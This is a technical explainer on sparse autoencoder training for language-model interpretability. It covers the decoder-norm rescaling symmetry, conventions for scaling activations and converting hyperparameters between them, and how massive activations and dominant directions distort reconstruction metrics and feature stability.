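# Activation scaling and decoder norm constraints in sparse autoencoder training

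## What a sparse autoencoder learns and why its scale must be fixed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal numbers of a larger network into pieces a person can interpret. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it produces a vector of n numbers for each token. This vector, the activation x, is the SAE's input. The individual coordinates of x seldom mean much. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a one-layer language model that fired on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

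One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, which works if few concepts are present at once. If that is right, x is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the task is to recover that list. An SAE learns m directions, with m usually much larger than n. For each x, it assigns every direction a non-negative number, and most of these numbers are zero. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, n was 512 and m was 4,096, and they trained on about 8 billion activations.

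This description leaves the length of each direction unspecified. A vector of length 6 can be written as 6 times a direction of length 1, or as 1 times a direction of length 6. Both give the same vector, but the usual training objective gives the second a better score, for reasons unrelated to the language model under study.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer of m units, called features. The encoder consists of a matrix W_e with m rows and n columns and a bias b_e of m numbers. The decoder consists of a matrix W_d with n rows and m columns and a bias b_d of n numbers. Together they compute

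f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row i of W_e, written w_i, detects feature i. The i-th entry of f(x), written f_i(x), is the feature activation, and column i of W_d, written d_i, is the feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore b_d plus a sum of terms f_i(x) d_i. Some recipes, that of Bricken and colleagues among them, also subtract b_d from x before encoding, which changes nothing in the argument below.

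Training adjusts the weights to lower the average over the data of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) + … + f_m(x))

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum is the L1 penalty, which penalizes large feature activations, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the squared distance. Counting the active features would be closer to what researchers want, but small changes in the weights don't change the count, so it gives no gradient to train on. Bricken and colleagues instead average the squared error over the n coordinates and sum the penalty, so with n = 512, a λ from their recipe corresponds to 512λ in the formula above.

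The L1 penalty pushes feature activations below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) illustrates it with a single feature, a target of 1 and λ = 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + f, and its minimum is at f = 1/2, half the true value. For a target of size s, the same calculation gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, the penalty removes half of a signal of size 1, 5% of a signal of size 10, and all of a signal of size 0.4, so the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations.

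### Measuring the result

L0 is the mean number of features active on a token. It is a simple count, but it can change a lot when little else does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, Tom Conerly and colleagues mention cases where training twice as long with half as many features cut L0 by 30% but changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%.

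The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) normalises its errors this way, and *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports one minus this ratio as explained variance. Multiplying all the activations and their reconstructions by 10 increases the raw squared error a hundredfold but leaves the FVU unchanged. However, a few massive activations (unusually large values at a few token positions) can dominate the FVU's denominator.

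A dead feature is one that has not fired over a chosen, large number of tokens. Both Gao and colleagues and the Anthropic team use 10 million. Dead features waste capacity and can make up most of the network. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures, against 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 activations with their two remedies. The cut-off is unreliable for very rare features. Bricken and colleagues describe a cluster of features that were almost never interpretable and that, in one run, fired on roughly one token in ten million. A feature that rare has a better than one-in-three chance of not firing during a 10-million-token count, so it may be classed as alive in one evaluation and dead in the next. Anthropic later attributed the cluster to the L1 penalty, which made features stop firing before they had learned a useful direction.

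### Four variants

Most later designs try to get sparsity without the shrinkage.

Gated SAEs split the encoder into two paths. The first determines whether a feature is active, and the second estimates how strongly it activates. The L1 penalty applies only to the first. The paths share the directions of their encoder rows, so the split adds only 2m parameters.

**TopK SAEs** keep the k largest encoder outputs on each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction. The loss is the reconstruction error plus any term used to discourage dead features.

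**BatchTopK SAEs** keep the largest feature activations across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of k per token, so some tokens can use more features than others. Whether a feature fires during training therefore depends partly on the other tokens in the batch.

**JumpReLU SAEs** give each feature a learned threshold θ_i. Encoder outputs below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains them on a direct L0 penalty, using an approximate gradient computed from the outputs in a narrow window around the threshold.

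### The rescaling symmetry

For any feature i of a standard ReLU SAE and any number c greater than 1, we can divide the feature's encoder row w_i and encoder bias by c and multiply its decoder column d_i by c. Because ReLU(z/c) = ReLU(z)/c for positive c, the feature's activation becomes f_i(x)/c. Its contribution to the reconstruction is then (f_i(x)/c)(c d_i) = f_i(x) d_i, the same as before. The same tokens activate the feature and the squared error is unchanged, but the L1 penalty on the feature falls by a factor of c.

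A two-dimensional case with one feature shows the sizes involved. Let x = (3, 4), b_d = 0 and λ = 0.1.

| c | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Decoder column | f(x) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 10 | (0.06, 0.08) | −0.05 | (6, 8) | 0.45 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.295 |
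| 100 | (0.006, 0.008) | −0.005 | (60, 80) | 0.045 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 0.0045 | 0.2545 |

The loss drops by more than half between the first row and the second, but the SAE describes x no better and no more sparsely than before. There is no best c, since a larger c always lowers the loss a little more. A feature whose decoder column has length ℓ incurs a sparsity penalty of only λ/ℓ for each unit of length it adds to the reconstruction. When ℓ is large enough, a spurious feature that fires on every token adds almost nothing to the loss, and the penalty no longer produces sparsity. Real training takes a finite number of small steps and would get only part of the way there, but at every step, lengthening the columns further would lower the loss. Each of the m features has its own c, so the loss leaves m separate scales undetermined.

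Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this as their reason for constraining the decoder, and Brzozowski and Chung call the property homogeneity. The two remedies in use are holding every decoder column at length 1 and multiplying each f_i in the penalty by the length of its column.

How much this problem affects an SAE variant depends on how the variant enforces sparsity. Gated SAEs keep an L1 penalty on the gate, so they have the same problem in full. A TopK SAE has no penalty to evade, but dividing one feature's encoder row by 10 lowers its rank and may drop it out of the top k, so column lengths influence which features fire. When all columns have length 1, f_i(x) is the length of the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction, and TopK keeps the k longest vectors. In a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 penalty, a rescaling that divides the threshold by c along with the encoder row and bias changes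 neither the reconstruction nor the count of active features, so the loss stays the same. Scale still affects the gradient, which is estimated using a window around the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a window of width 0.001 for activations normalised to a mean square of 1, and shrinking the encoder outputs puts more of them inside a window of that width.

### Where the constraint comes from

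The same scale problem arises in sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in the 1990s in work on the visual cortex. Sparse coding writes each data vector as a weighted sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Later work generalised it under the name dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues regard the SAE as an approximation to dictionary learning that takes little compute and scales to billions of data points. Classical sparse coding has no encoder, and an inner optimisation finds the coefficients for each vector, so the symmetry is easier to see. Unless something bounds the size of the elements, doubling an element and halving its coefficient lowers any penalty that grows with the coefficients, without changing the reconstruction.

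*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason for normalising each feature vector in its SAEs. The problem is milder there than in the case above because the decoder is the transpose of the encoder (tied weights), so lengthening a feature's vector also raises its activation. A more negative bias can cancel that increase if the feature always appears at the same strength, but not if its strength varies. The full symmetry appears when the encoder and decoder are separate, as in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, who held the decoder columns at unit length.

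### What a recipe has to fix, and why it matters to a reader

Closing the loophole in the penalty settles the scale of the decoder, but the scale of the inputs and the initialisation together with the learning rate still have to be chosen. The input scale matters because λ, the thresholds and the gradient window are in the same units as x, as the shrinkage example showed. The initialisation and learning rate interact because Adam, the optimiser in most of these recipes, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the learning rate behaves roughly like a distance in weight space. A step of a given length rotates a decoder column of length 0.1 through about ten times the angle it rotates a column of length 1. Two SAEs that start out computing the same function will therefore train differently if one is a rescaled copy of the other.

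In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team multiplies the data by one constant so that activations have an average length of √n, includes the decoder's column lengths in the sparsity penalty, and draws the initial decoder entries uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. It suggests a default learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. The team has not extensively ablated all of these decisions, and Bricken and colleagues said something similar about their own modifications in 2023. The published recipes are therefore better evidence of what worked for one team than of which choices mattered.

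Scale also matters to people who read SAE results but never train one. The feature activations of 4.5 and 0.045 in the table describe the same event, so saying that a feature "fired at 4.5" means little without the length of its decoder column. Values of λ and the loss need similar context. Anthropic cautions that losses computed with different L1 coefficients are not comparable and that its L1 figures depend on how it normalises the activations. Differences in scaling can also affect comparisons between architectures. When Anthropic checked the gains claimed for Gated and TopK SAEs, it found both clearly better than the L1 baseline and about equal to each other, but it constrained the decoder norm on the TopK SAE and not on the Gated one. The near-tie therefore reflects each architecture combined with its norm rule, rather than the architectures alone.

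There is some evidence that these choices also change which features an SAE finds. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) trained four families of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and relaxed one constraint at a time. With tied, unit-length weights and no bias, features that often fired together ended up close to perpendicular. Letting the length of the encoder rows vary, adding a bias, or untying the encoder left some of those pairs with overlapping directions. The angle between two features therefore depends on how the SAE was set up as well as on the model. The paper's theory covers only small training steps during which the set of active features does not change, and the paper does not claim that either geometry is better.

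Fixing the scale does not solve every problem in SAE training. Brzozowski and Chung name the rescaling freedom as one source of disagreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds. But they measure agreement by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the free scale can affect their measure only by changing how training proceeds. They also use the length-weighted penalty throughout, and roughly 20% of the features in their standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features still end up dead.

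## Scaling activations by a single constant

The raw activations at one layer of a language model can be a hundred times longer than those at another. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for *Gemma Scope* across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, where activation norms (Euclidean lengths) varied over several orders of magnitude. With such variation, a λ that works well at one layer may produce a useless SAE at the next.

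The simplest remedy is to divide every activation in the dataset by the same number. This preserves the angles between activations and the ratios of their lengths, so it loses no information, whereas per-token normalisation discards the length of each token's activation.

### Two conventions

Anthropic scales activations by a single constant so that their average norm is √n, where n is the activation dimension. This gives a typical coordinate a magnitude of about 1. Anthropic adopted the rule in April 2024 so that a given sparsity coefficient λ would have the same effect for transformers of different sizes, and its January 2025 recipe keeps the rule for the same reason.

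Lieberum and colleagues instead scaled activations so that the squared norm of the whole vector averages 1, which makes a typical coordinate about 1/√n in size. They wanted λ and the JumpReLU bandwidth (the width of the gradient window) to transfer across layers, and across the attention output, MLP output and residual stream within a layer. They were able to use one bandwidth and one learning rate for every run. This is decent practical evidence for the approach, but every SAE in the release had scaled inputs, so there is no unscaled group for comparison.

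McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, keep the unit mean squared norm for Gemma 3, but they scale each layer separately for crosscoders and other models that work on several layers at once. With one shared constant, a layer whose norms are 10 times larger would contribute about 100 times as much squared error for the same relative error, so training would mostly reduce that layer's error. They report that separate scaling makes training more stable, especially when they start from the weights of single-layer SAEs. The drawback is that a crosscoder feature's decoder columns are in different units at different layers.

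The first Gemma Scope release makes an exception to its scaling rule for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. It scales both the input and the output by a single constant computed from the input. This does not fix the size of the outputs the transcoders have to predict, so a λ that suits the SAEs may not suit the transcoders.

### Converting settings from one scale to another

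Suppose we multiply every input activation by a positive constant α. If we also multiply both biases by α and leave the encoder and decoder weights unchanged, every feature activation scales by α, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), and so does the reconstruction. The new SAE is therefore equivalent to the old one up to a change of units.

The loss does not change so neatly. The squared error grows by α² while the L1 penalty grows only by α:

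L = α² ‖x − x̂‖² + λ′ α (f_1(x) + … + f_m(x))

To keep the same balance between reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, the new coefficient λ′ must equal αλ. The shrinkage formula gives the same result, since a feature of size αs shrinks to αs − λ′/2, which equals α(s − λ/2) only if λ′ = αλ. An L0 penalty counts active features, and scaling doesn't change that count, so its coefficient must be multiplied by α² to match the growth in squared error.

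With Anthropic's default of λ = 5 and a model with n = 768, scaling the average norm from √768 ≈ 27.7 to 1 means α = 1/27.7 ≈ 0.036, so λ becomes 5 × 0.036 ≈ 0.18. The table applies the same α to the other settings. Its tanh penalty comes from Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which adds λ_S tanh(c f_i ‖d_i‖) to the loss for each feature, a smooth approximation to counting active features. The pre-activation penalty, from the same recipe, applies when a feature's pre-activation is below its threshold.

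| Setting | Rule | At norm √768 | At norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 coefficient λ | × α | 5 | 0.18 |
| L0 coefficient | × α² | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Tanh coefficient λ_S | × α² | 20 | 0.026 |
| Tanh steepness c | ÷ α | 4 | 111 |
| Pre-activation coefficient | × α | 0.000003 | 0.00000011 |
| JumpReLU bandwidth | × α | 2 | 0.072 |
| Thresholds and biases | × α | 1 | 0.036 |
| Number of active features k | unchanged | 32 | 32 |

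Converting published numbers to the same input scale brings some closer together and moves others further apart. After conversion, Anthropic's bandwidth is about 72 times the 0.001 used in Gemma Scope. The two bandwidths are used somewhat differently, since Anthropic sends the resulting gradient to all the parameters and Lieberum and colleagues use it for the thresholds, but a gap that size is not an artefact of units. For their L1 baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.0017 to 0.017 on inputs of length 1. At norm √768 these would be 0.047 to 0.47, still less than a tenth of Anthropic's 5. This comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues also normalise the squared error by a constant they compute at the start of training, which shifts λ too.

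Dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations reverses the rule for adjusting λ. Multiplying x by α then leaves the error term unchanged while the L1 term still grows, so λ has to be divided by α. If λ is held fixed, a layer with larger raw activations gets too strong a penalty with this normalised error and too weak a penalty with plain squared error. SAELens' *Training SAEs*, an older tutorial for a popular open-source library, has a setting for normalising the error and leaves it off. With the unsquared distance ‖x − x̂‖, λ doesn't need to change, because the distance and the L1 penalty both scale by α.

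The last row of the table is relevant to advice in *Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025), which recommends the √n convention for TopK SAEs so that the same k means the same thing across model sizes. This is Anthropic's justification with k in place of λ, but it doesn't hold for k, because multiplying all the encoder outputs by a constant preserves their ranking and the k largest are still the same features. Scaling can still help a TopK SAE through its effect on the optimiser.

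### Does λ then mean the same thing everywhere?

Keeping λ fixed as n changes has different effects under the two conventions. A λ of 5 at norm √n corresponds to 0.18 at norm 1 if n is 768, but to only 0.078 if n is 4,096. Keeping λ = 5 under Anthropic's rule therefore weakens the penalty, relative to the length of the activations, as models get wider, while keeping λ fixed under the unit-norm rule does not.

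Whether the √n rule or the unit-norm rule is better depends on how many features are active in a wider model. If an activation of length √n is the sum of K perpendicular features of equal length s, then K s² = n. If K grows in proportion to n, s stays the same, and a fixed λ under the √n rule removes the same fraction of each feature at every width. If K stays at 50, s is 3.9 for n = 768 and 9.1 for n = 4,096, so the shrinkage of λ/2 = 2.5 removes 64% of each feature in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. Under the unit-norm rule, a fixed λ would remove the same fraction in both models. Real features are neither perpendicular nor equal in length, so this calculation only indicates the direction of the effect.

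Even at a fixed scale, equal λ does not produce equal sparsity. In April 2024 Anthropic published results for SAEs with 131,072 features, all trained at λ = 5. L0 was 39 on the MLP of a one-layer model (normalised error 0.07), 70 on an MLP in a four-layer model (0.13) and 33 on the same four-layer model's residual stream (0.16). Scaling by a single constant puts the activations in common units, but some activations are harder than others to write as a short sum of features. I expect λ to need some tuning for each site under either convention.

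### Optimiser settings that do not adjust by themselves

The rules above describe where training should end up, but whether it gets there also depends on Adam, whose steps do not grow with the activations. The encoder and decoder weights are the same at every input scale, so they can keep the same learning rate. The biases grow with α, so their learning rate should too, but most recipes use one learning rate for all parameters.

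Anthropic's April 2024 defaults are a learning rate of 0.00005 and 200,000 training steps. Adam moves a parameter by about one learning rate per step when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, so a bias coordinate that starts at 0 and has to reach 1 needs around 20,000 steps, a tenth of the run. If the activations were 100 times larger, the coordinate would have to reach 100, which would take 2 million steps, ten times the length of the run. If the activations were scaled to unit norm, it would have to reach only 0.036, which would take about 700 steps.

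Gao and colleagues note that the decoder bias's learning rate should in theory scale linearly with the norm of the data, but they found that an extremely wide range of learning rates made little difference to quality. They start this bias at the geometric median of a sample of the data, so it needs to change little during training. Lieberum and colleagues, like Anthropic, start it at zero, so the finding may not apply to their training methods.

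Thresholds have the same problem if the SAE learns them directly. Anthropic's 2025 recipe avoids it by learning the logarithm of each threshold. Multiplying a threshold by α then adds ln α to its logarithm, and a step of a given size in the logarithm changes the threshold by the same percentage at any scale.

Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, also depends on scale. Multiplying x by α, with the settings adjusted as in the table, multiplies the weight gradients by α² and the bias gradients by α. Anthropic clips at 1. Moving that recipe from norm √768 to norm 1 makes the weight gradients 768 times smaller, so a limit of 1 might never take effect. No single new limit reproduces the old behaviour exactly, because the bias gradients shrink only by a factor of √768. This could matter in large runs, since Gao and colleagues needed clipping to keep their GPT-4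 SAEs from diverging at higher learning rates.

Small gradients cause trouble in Adam because the size of its updates doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient only while the gradient is well above ε, a tiny constant in the update's denominator. Gao and colleagues, whose inputs have length 1, found that their gradients were often too small to meet this condition, so they lowered ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and further in some of the largest. Lieberum and colleagues use 10⁻⁸, also at unit scale.

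### Which average, and over which tokens

Anthropic averages the norm, while Lieberum and colleagues average its square. The difference would not matter if all tokens had the same norm. But if 99% of tokens have norm 1 and 1% have norm 100, the mean norm is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99. The mean squared norm is 0.99 + 100 = 100.99, and its square root is 10.05, about five times the mean norm.

On such data, converting λ = 5 to 0.18 gives a value about five times too large; the correct value is 0.036. Under Anthropic's rule with n = 768, an ordinary token has length 27.7/1.99 ≈ 13.9, and shrinkage of 2.5 is 18% of that. Under the Gemma Scope rule, an ordinary token has length 1/10.05 ≈ 0.10, and a λ of 0.18 causes shrinkage of 0.09, enough to eliminate almost any feature. Computing both averages on the actual data and taking α from their ratio, rather than from √n alone, avoids this error.

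The long tokens in this example are plausible. Gao and colleagues believe that one of the main effects of normalising each token is to reduce the weight of the first positions in a text, which implies that activations there are unusually long. If only the first token of each text has norm 100 and the rest have norm 1, the result depends on text length. With 64 tokens per text, the mean norm is 2.5 and the root mean square is 12.5. With 1,024 tokens, they are 1.1 and 3.3. Two teams applying the same rule to the same model could therefore get constants that differ by a factor of two to four because they used texts of different lengths.

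Lieberum and colleagues exclude beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. Most importantly, the sample used to compute the constant should include the same kinds of tokens as the training data. If the sample includes the beginning-of-text token but the training data doesn't, the constant will be too large, and the scaled activation vector of every ordinary token will be too short.

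The number of tokens in the sample matters less. For the 1%-at-norm-100 data, the relative standard error of the mean norm is about 4.95/√N for N independent tokens. That is 5% for 10,000 tokens and 0.7% for 524,288, the default sample in OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data.config*, part of a library for SAEs on vision models. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so the real error is somewhat larger. But a 1% error in the constant has the same effect as a 1% error in an L1 coefficient, which is trivial when researchers choose between values such as 2, 5 and 10. Recomputing the constant on every batch would be worse, because with 4,096 tokens it would fluctuate by about 8% and the same activation would reach the SAE at a different size each time.

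Lieberum and colleagues also tested the effect of refitting the constant for new data. They applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version, with and without rescaling the new activations to the old average norm. Rescaling lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse.

### Centring

Activations usually have a nonzero mean, which can be subtracted before training or learned by the SAE's decoder bias. Stevens advises against bothering with subtraction, since the bias can learn the mean, and Lieberum and colleagues also rely on the bias.

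If a recipe does subtract the mean, the order of operations matters. Writing μ for the mean activation,

E‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖²

so a large mean can account for much of the norm. Say the mean squared norm is 1 and μ has length 0.8. The remainder has a root mean square norm of 0.6. A team that scales first and centres afterwards trains on vectors of size 0.6, whereas a team that centres first trains on vectors of size 1. At the same λ, the first team's L1 penalty is effectively 1.67 times as strong. An SAE that learns the mean through its bias is in the first team's position once the bias has converged.

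Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates, which is one number per token. This is easy to confuse with subtracting the average activation across the dataset.

### What the open-source libraries do

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the current guide for the SAELens library, describes an option called normalize_activations. Setting it to "expected_average_only_in" selects Anthropic's convention, and the developers recommend this value for anyone using Anthropic's JumpReLU settings. The guide's full example for an L1 SAE uses this value with λ = 5. A shorter example further down also uses λ = 5 but doesn't set the option, so the strength of the penalty will depend on the layer unless the user adds it.

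The guide also gives an example of DeepMind's version of JumpReLU that uses Anthropic's scaling, with n = 1,024 and a bandwidth of 0.01. DeepMind's own bandwidth of 0.001 would be 0.032 at that scale, about three times as large as the example's. The developers suggest increasing the bandwidth if L0 fails to fall during training. Lieberum and colleagues similarly warn that too small a bandwidth makes the gradients so noisy that the thresholds may not train. The guide doesn't describe this as a units problem, but converting the bandwidth to the new scale would be a sensible first step.

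Matching pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time until the remaining error falls below a threshold. SAELens does not scale this threshold to the inputs, so it also needs to be set with care. The SAELens developers say a suitable value may be 10 or even 50, depending on the model and layer.

Marks, Karvonen and Mueller offer the Gemma Scope convention as an option in *dictionary_learning*. The option is also called normalize_activations, but it sets the mean squared norm to 1, so the two libraries' scales differ by a factor of about √n. They describe it as very helpful for moving settings between layers and models. The library rescales the weights before saving, so users can feed the SAE raw activations.

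The usage example in EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* passes a model's hidden states to the encoder without scaling them. The library trains TopK SAEs, which have no λ to convert, so skipping the scaling matters less than it would with an L1 penalty. *Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs* also includes TopK SAEs trained on raw activations, alongside others for which SAELens normalised each token.

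It is easy to copy an L1 coefficient without the activation scale it was chosen for. The OpenMOSS library defaults to 0.00008, which is 62,500 times smaller than the 5 in the SAELens guide. A third-party SAELens guide from Nous Research pairs 0.00008 with Anthropic's scaling at n = 768. If the loss sums the squared error over coordinates, as in Anthropic's formula, the shrinkage is 0.00004 on activations of length 28. Even if the loss averaged over coordinates, the coefficient would be equivalent to 0.06, about 80 times smaller than Anthropic's default.

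## Treating high-norm tokens and dominant directions

Scaling all activations by a single constant cannot stop a few high-norm tokens from dominating the loss. If one token's activation has 50 times the norm of another's, the same relative error on it adds 2,500 times as much to the squared error. In many language models, the activations of these high-norm tokens also point in almost the same direction, so that direction carries most of the layer's variance.

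Massive activations are the usual cause of high-norm tokens and dominant directions. Early layers produce them, often at the first token of a text, and attention heads then use those positions as sinks for attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect across the layers of Pythia-160M. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, holds 5% of the variance of the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2, and more than 90% from layer 3 to layer 7. In untrained copies of the network, PC1 never holds much more than 5%, so the dominant direction comes from training.

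### Why a low FVU can hide a large error

Write w₁ for PC1's share of the variance. The squared error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, so

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

where FVU_content is the fraction of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE leaves unexplained. SAEs usually reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because so much of the loss depends on it. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

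FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

With w₁ = 0.9, the error outside PC1 is ten times the reported figure. The approximation held to within 0.2% on all nine models tested.

Their main experiment covers ten models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They took residual-stream activations from a middle layer on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and subtracted the mean, but did not rescale them. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and four times as many features as dimensions, resetting every decoder column to unit length after each step. To rank features by importance, they deleted them one at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the language model's loss rose. They counted a feature as shared if an SAE trained from another random seed had a decoder column whose cosine similarity to that feature's column was at least 0.7.

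| Model | PC1 share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Sharing, top 50 features | Sharing, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 4.0% | 62.4% |
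| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 39.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 6.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 87.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 92.0% | 58.1% |

The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Their total FVU is about 180 times lower than that of the Gemma-2-9B SAEs, but their FVU outside PC1 is higher.

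The sharing columns show that in seven of the ten models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the 50 most important features recurred across training runs less often than the average feature. This is surprising, because one would expect the features a model depends on most to turn up in every run. On GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

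### How TopK breaks up a dominant direction

Suppose an activation lies exactly along PC1, so x = a v, where v is a unit vector and a > 0. A single feature with decoder column v can reconstruct x, and so can two features with unit-length columns cos θ v ± sin θ u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. If both features have activation a/(2 cos θ), the u terms cancel and the sum is x. The TopK loss is zero for every choice of u and every θ below 90°, so training runs with different seeds reach different solutions.

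This also explains why the pieces look important. At θ = 80°, each of the two activations is 2.9a. Deleting both features loses x and gives a squared error of a². Deleting only one gives 8.3a², because the u part of the other no longer cancels. Delisle and Tan checked this on four models by deleting only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. This left the SAE's reconstruction of PC1 unchanged but reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

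They call the partly aligned features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its live features, and almost none recurred across seeds. On the massive tokens of GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie because, with columns at length 1, the sum of the feature activations is the total length of the vectors that the SAE adds together. That total is smallest when a single column points along PC1; at θ = 80° it is 5.8 times larger. Delisle and Tan added β times this sum to the TopK loss on GPT-2, with five seeds at each setting. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% at β = 0 to 14.8% at 0.03, 52.1% at 0.1 and 94.9% at 0.3. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the FVU outside PC1 from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The penalty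 therefore greatly changed which features look important, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A value of β can be reused only if the loss is scaled the same way. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, the same nominal β of 0.3 left a median of 53 live features and an L0 of 0.05. This may be because the loss averaged the squared error over the 768 coordinates instead of summing it, which would make the penalty 768 times as strong. Shrinkage would then be about 115, while a GPT-2 activation with PC1 removed typically has a norm of about 64, so only the massive tokens could activate any features. Those SAEs still explained 95% of the total variance, but none of the variance outside PC1.

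Other SAE variants behave as this account predicts. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had top-50 sharing of 95% to 100% on all eight models in the comparison. BatchTopK SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs whose thresholds followed a schedule, showed the same problem as TopK. Gated SAEs penalise the gate but not the magnitudes, and their top-50 sharing on GPT-2 was only 11%. Adding a penalty on the magnitudes raised it to 98%.

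Initializing one decoder column along PC1 helps less. On GPT-2, it cut the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%, but the FVU outside PC1 worsened from 0.149 to 0.165.

### Rescaling or dropping the long tokens

Delisle and Tan also compared several kinds of preprocessing on four models, with three seeds each and otherwise identical training. They undid the preprocessing before measuring error, so the errors for every method are in the original units. The table gives the FVU outside PC1 on all tokens.

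| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Each token at length 1 | 0.138 | 0.222 | – | – |
| Coordinate mean removed, then length 1 | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Training without long tokens | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| PCA whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| PC1 removed, 63 features plus PC1 | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |

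Interest in normalising SAE inputs goes back to an early post, *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao and colleagues subtract the coordinate mean from each token's activation and then divide by its length, which they say makes inputs count equally instead of in proportion to their norm. The squared error on x/‖x‖ is the squared error on x divided by ‖x‖², so the loss measures relative error. To recover the original activations, a user has to store each token's length and coordinate mean.

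How well such an SAE appears to perform depends on the units used. For one of the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues released, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total FVU in normalised units and 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units.

In their own training runs, per-token normalisation made almost no difference on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, helped slightly on Gemma-2-2B and hurt Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of the Qwen result may come from how they measure error. An SAE trained for equal relative error makes large absolute errors on high-norm tokens, and these count heavily when error is measured in the original units. Even with the standard SAE, the 1.9% of Qwen's tokens with the highest norms produce about a quarter of the error outside PC1. But the language model's loss, which does not depend on the units, also rose from 2.50 to 2.66.

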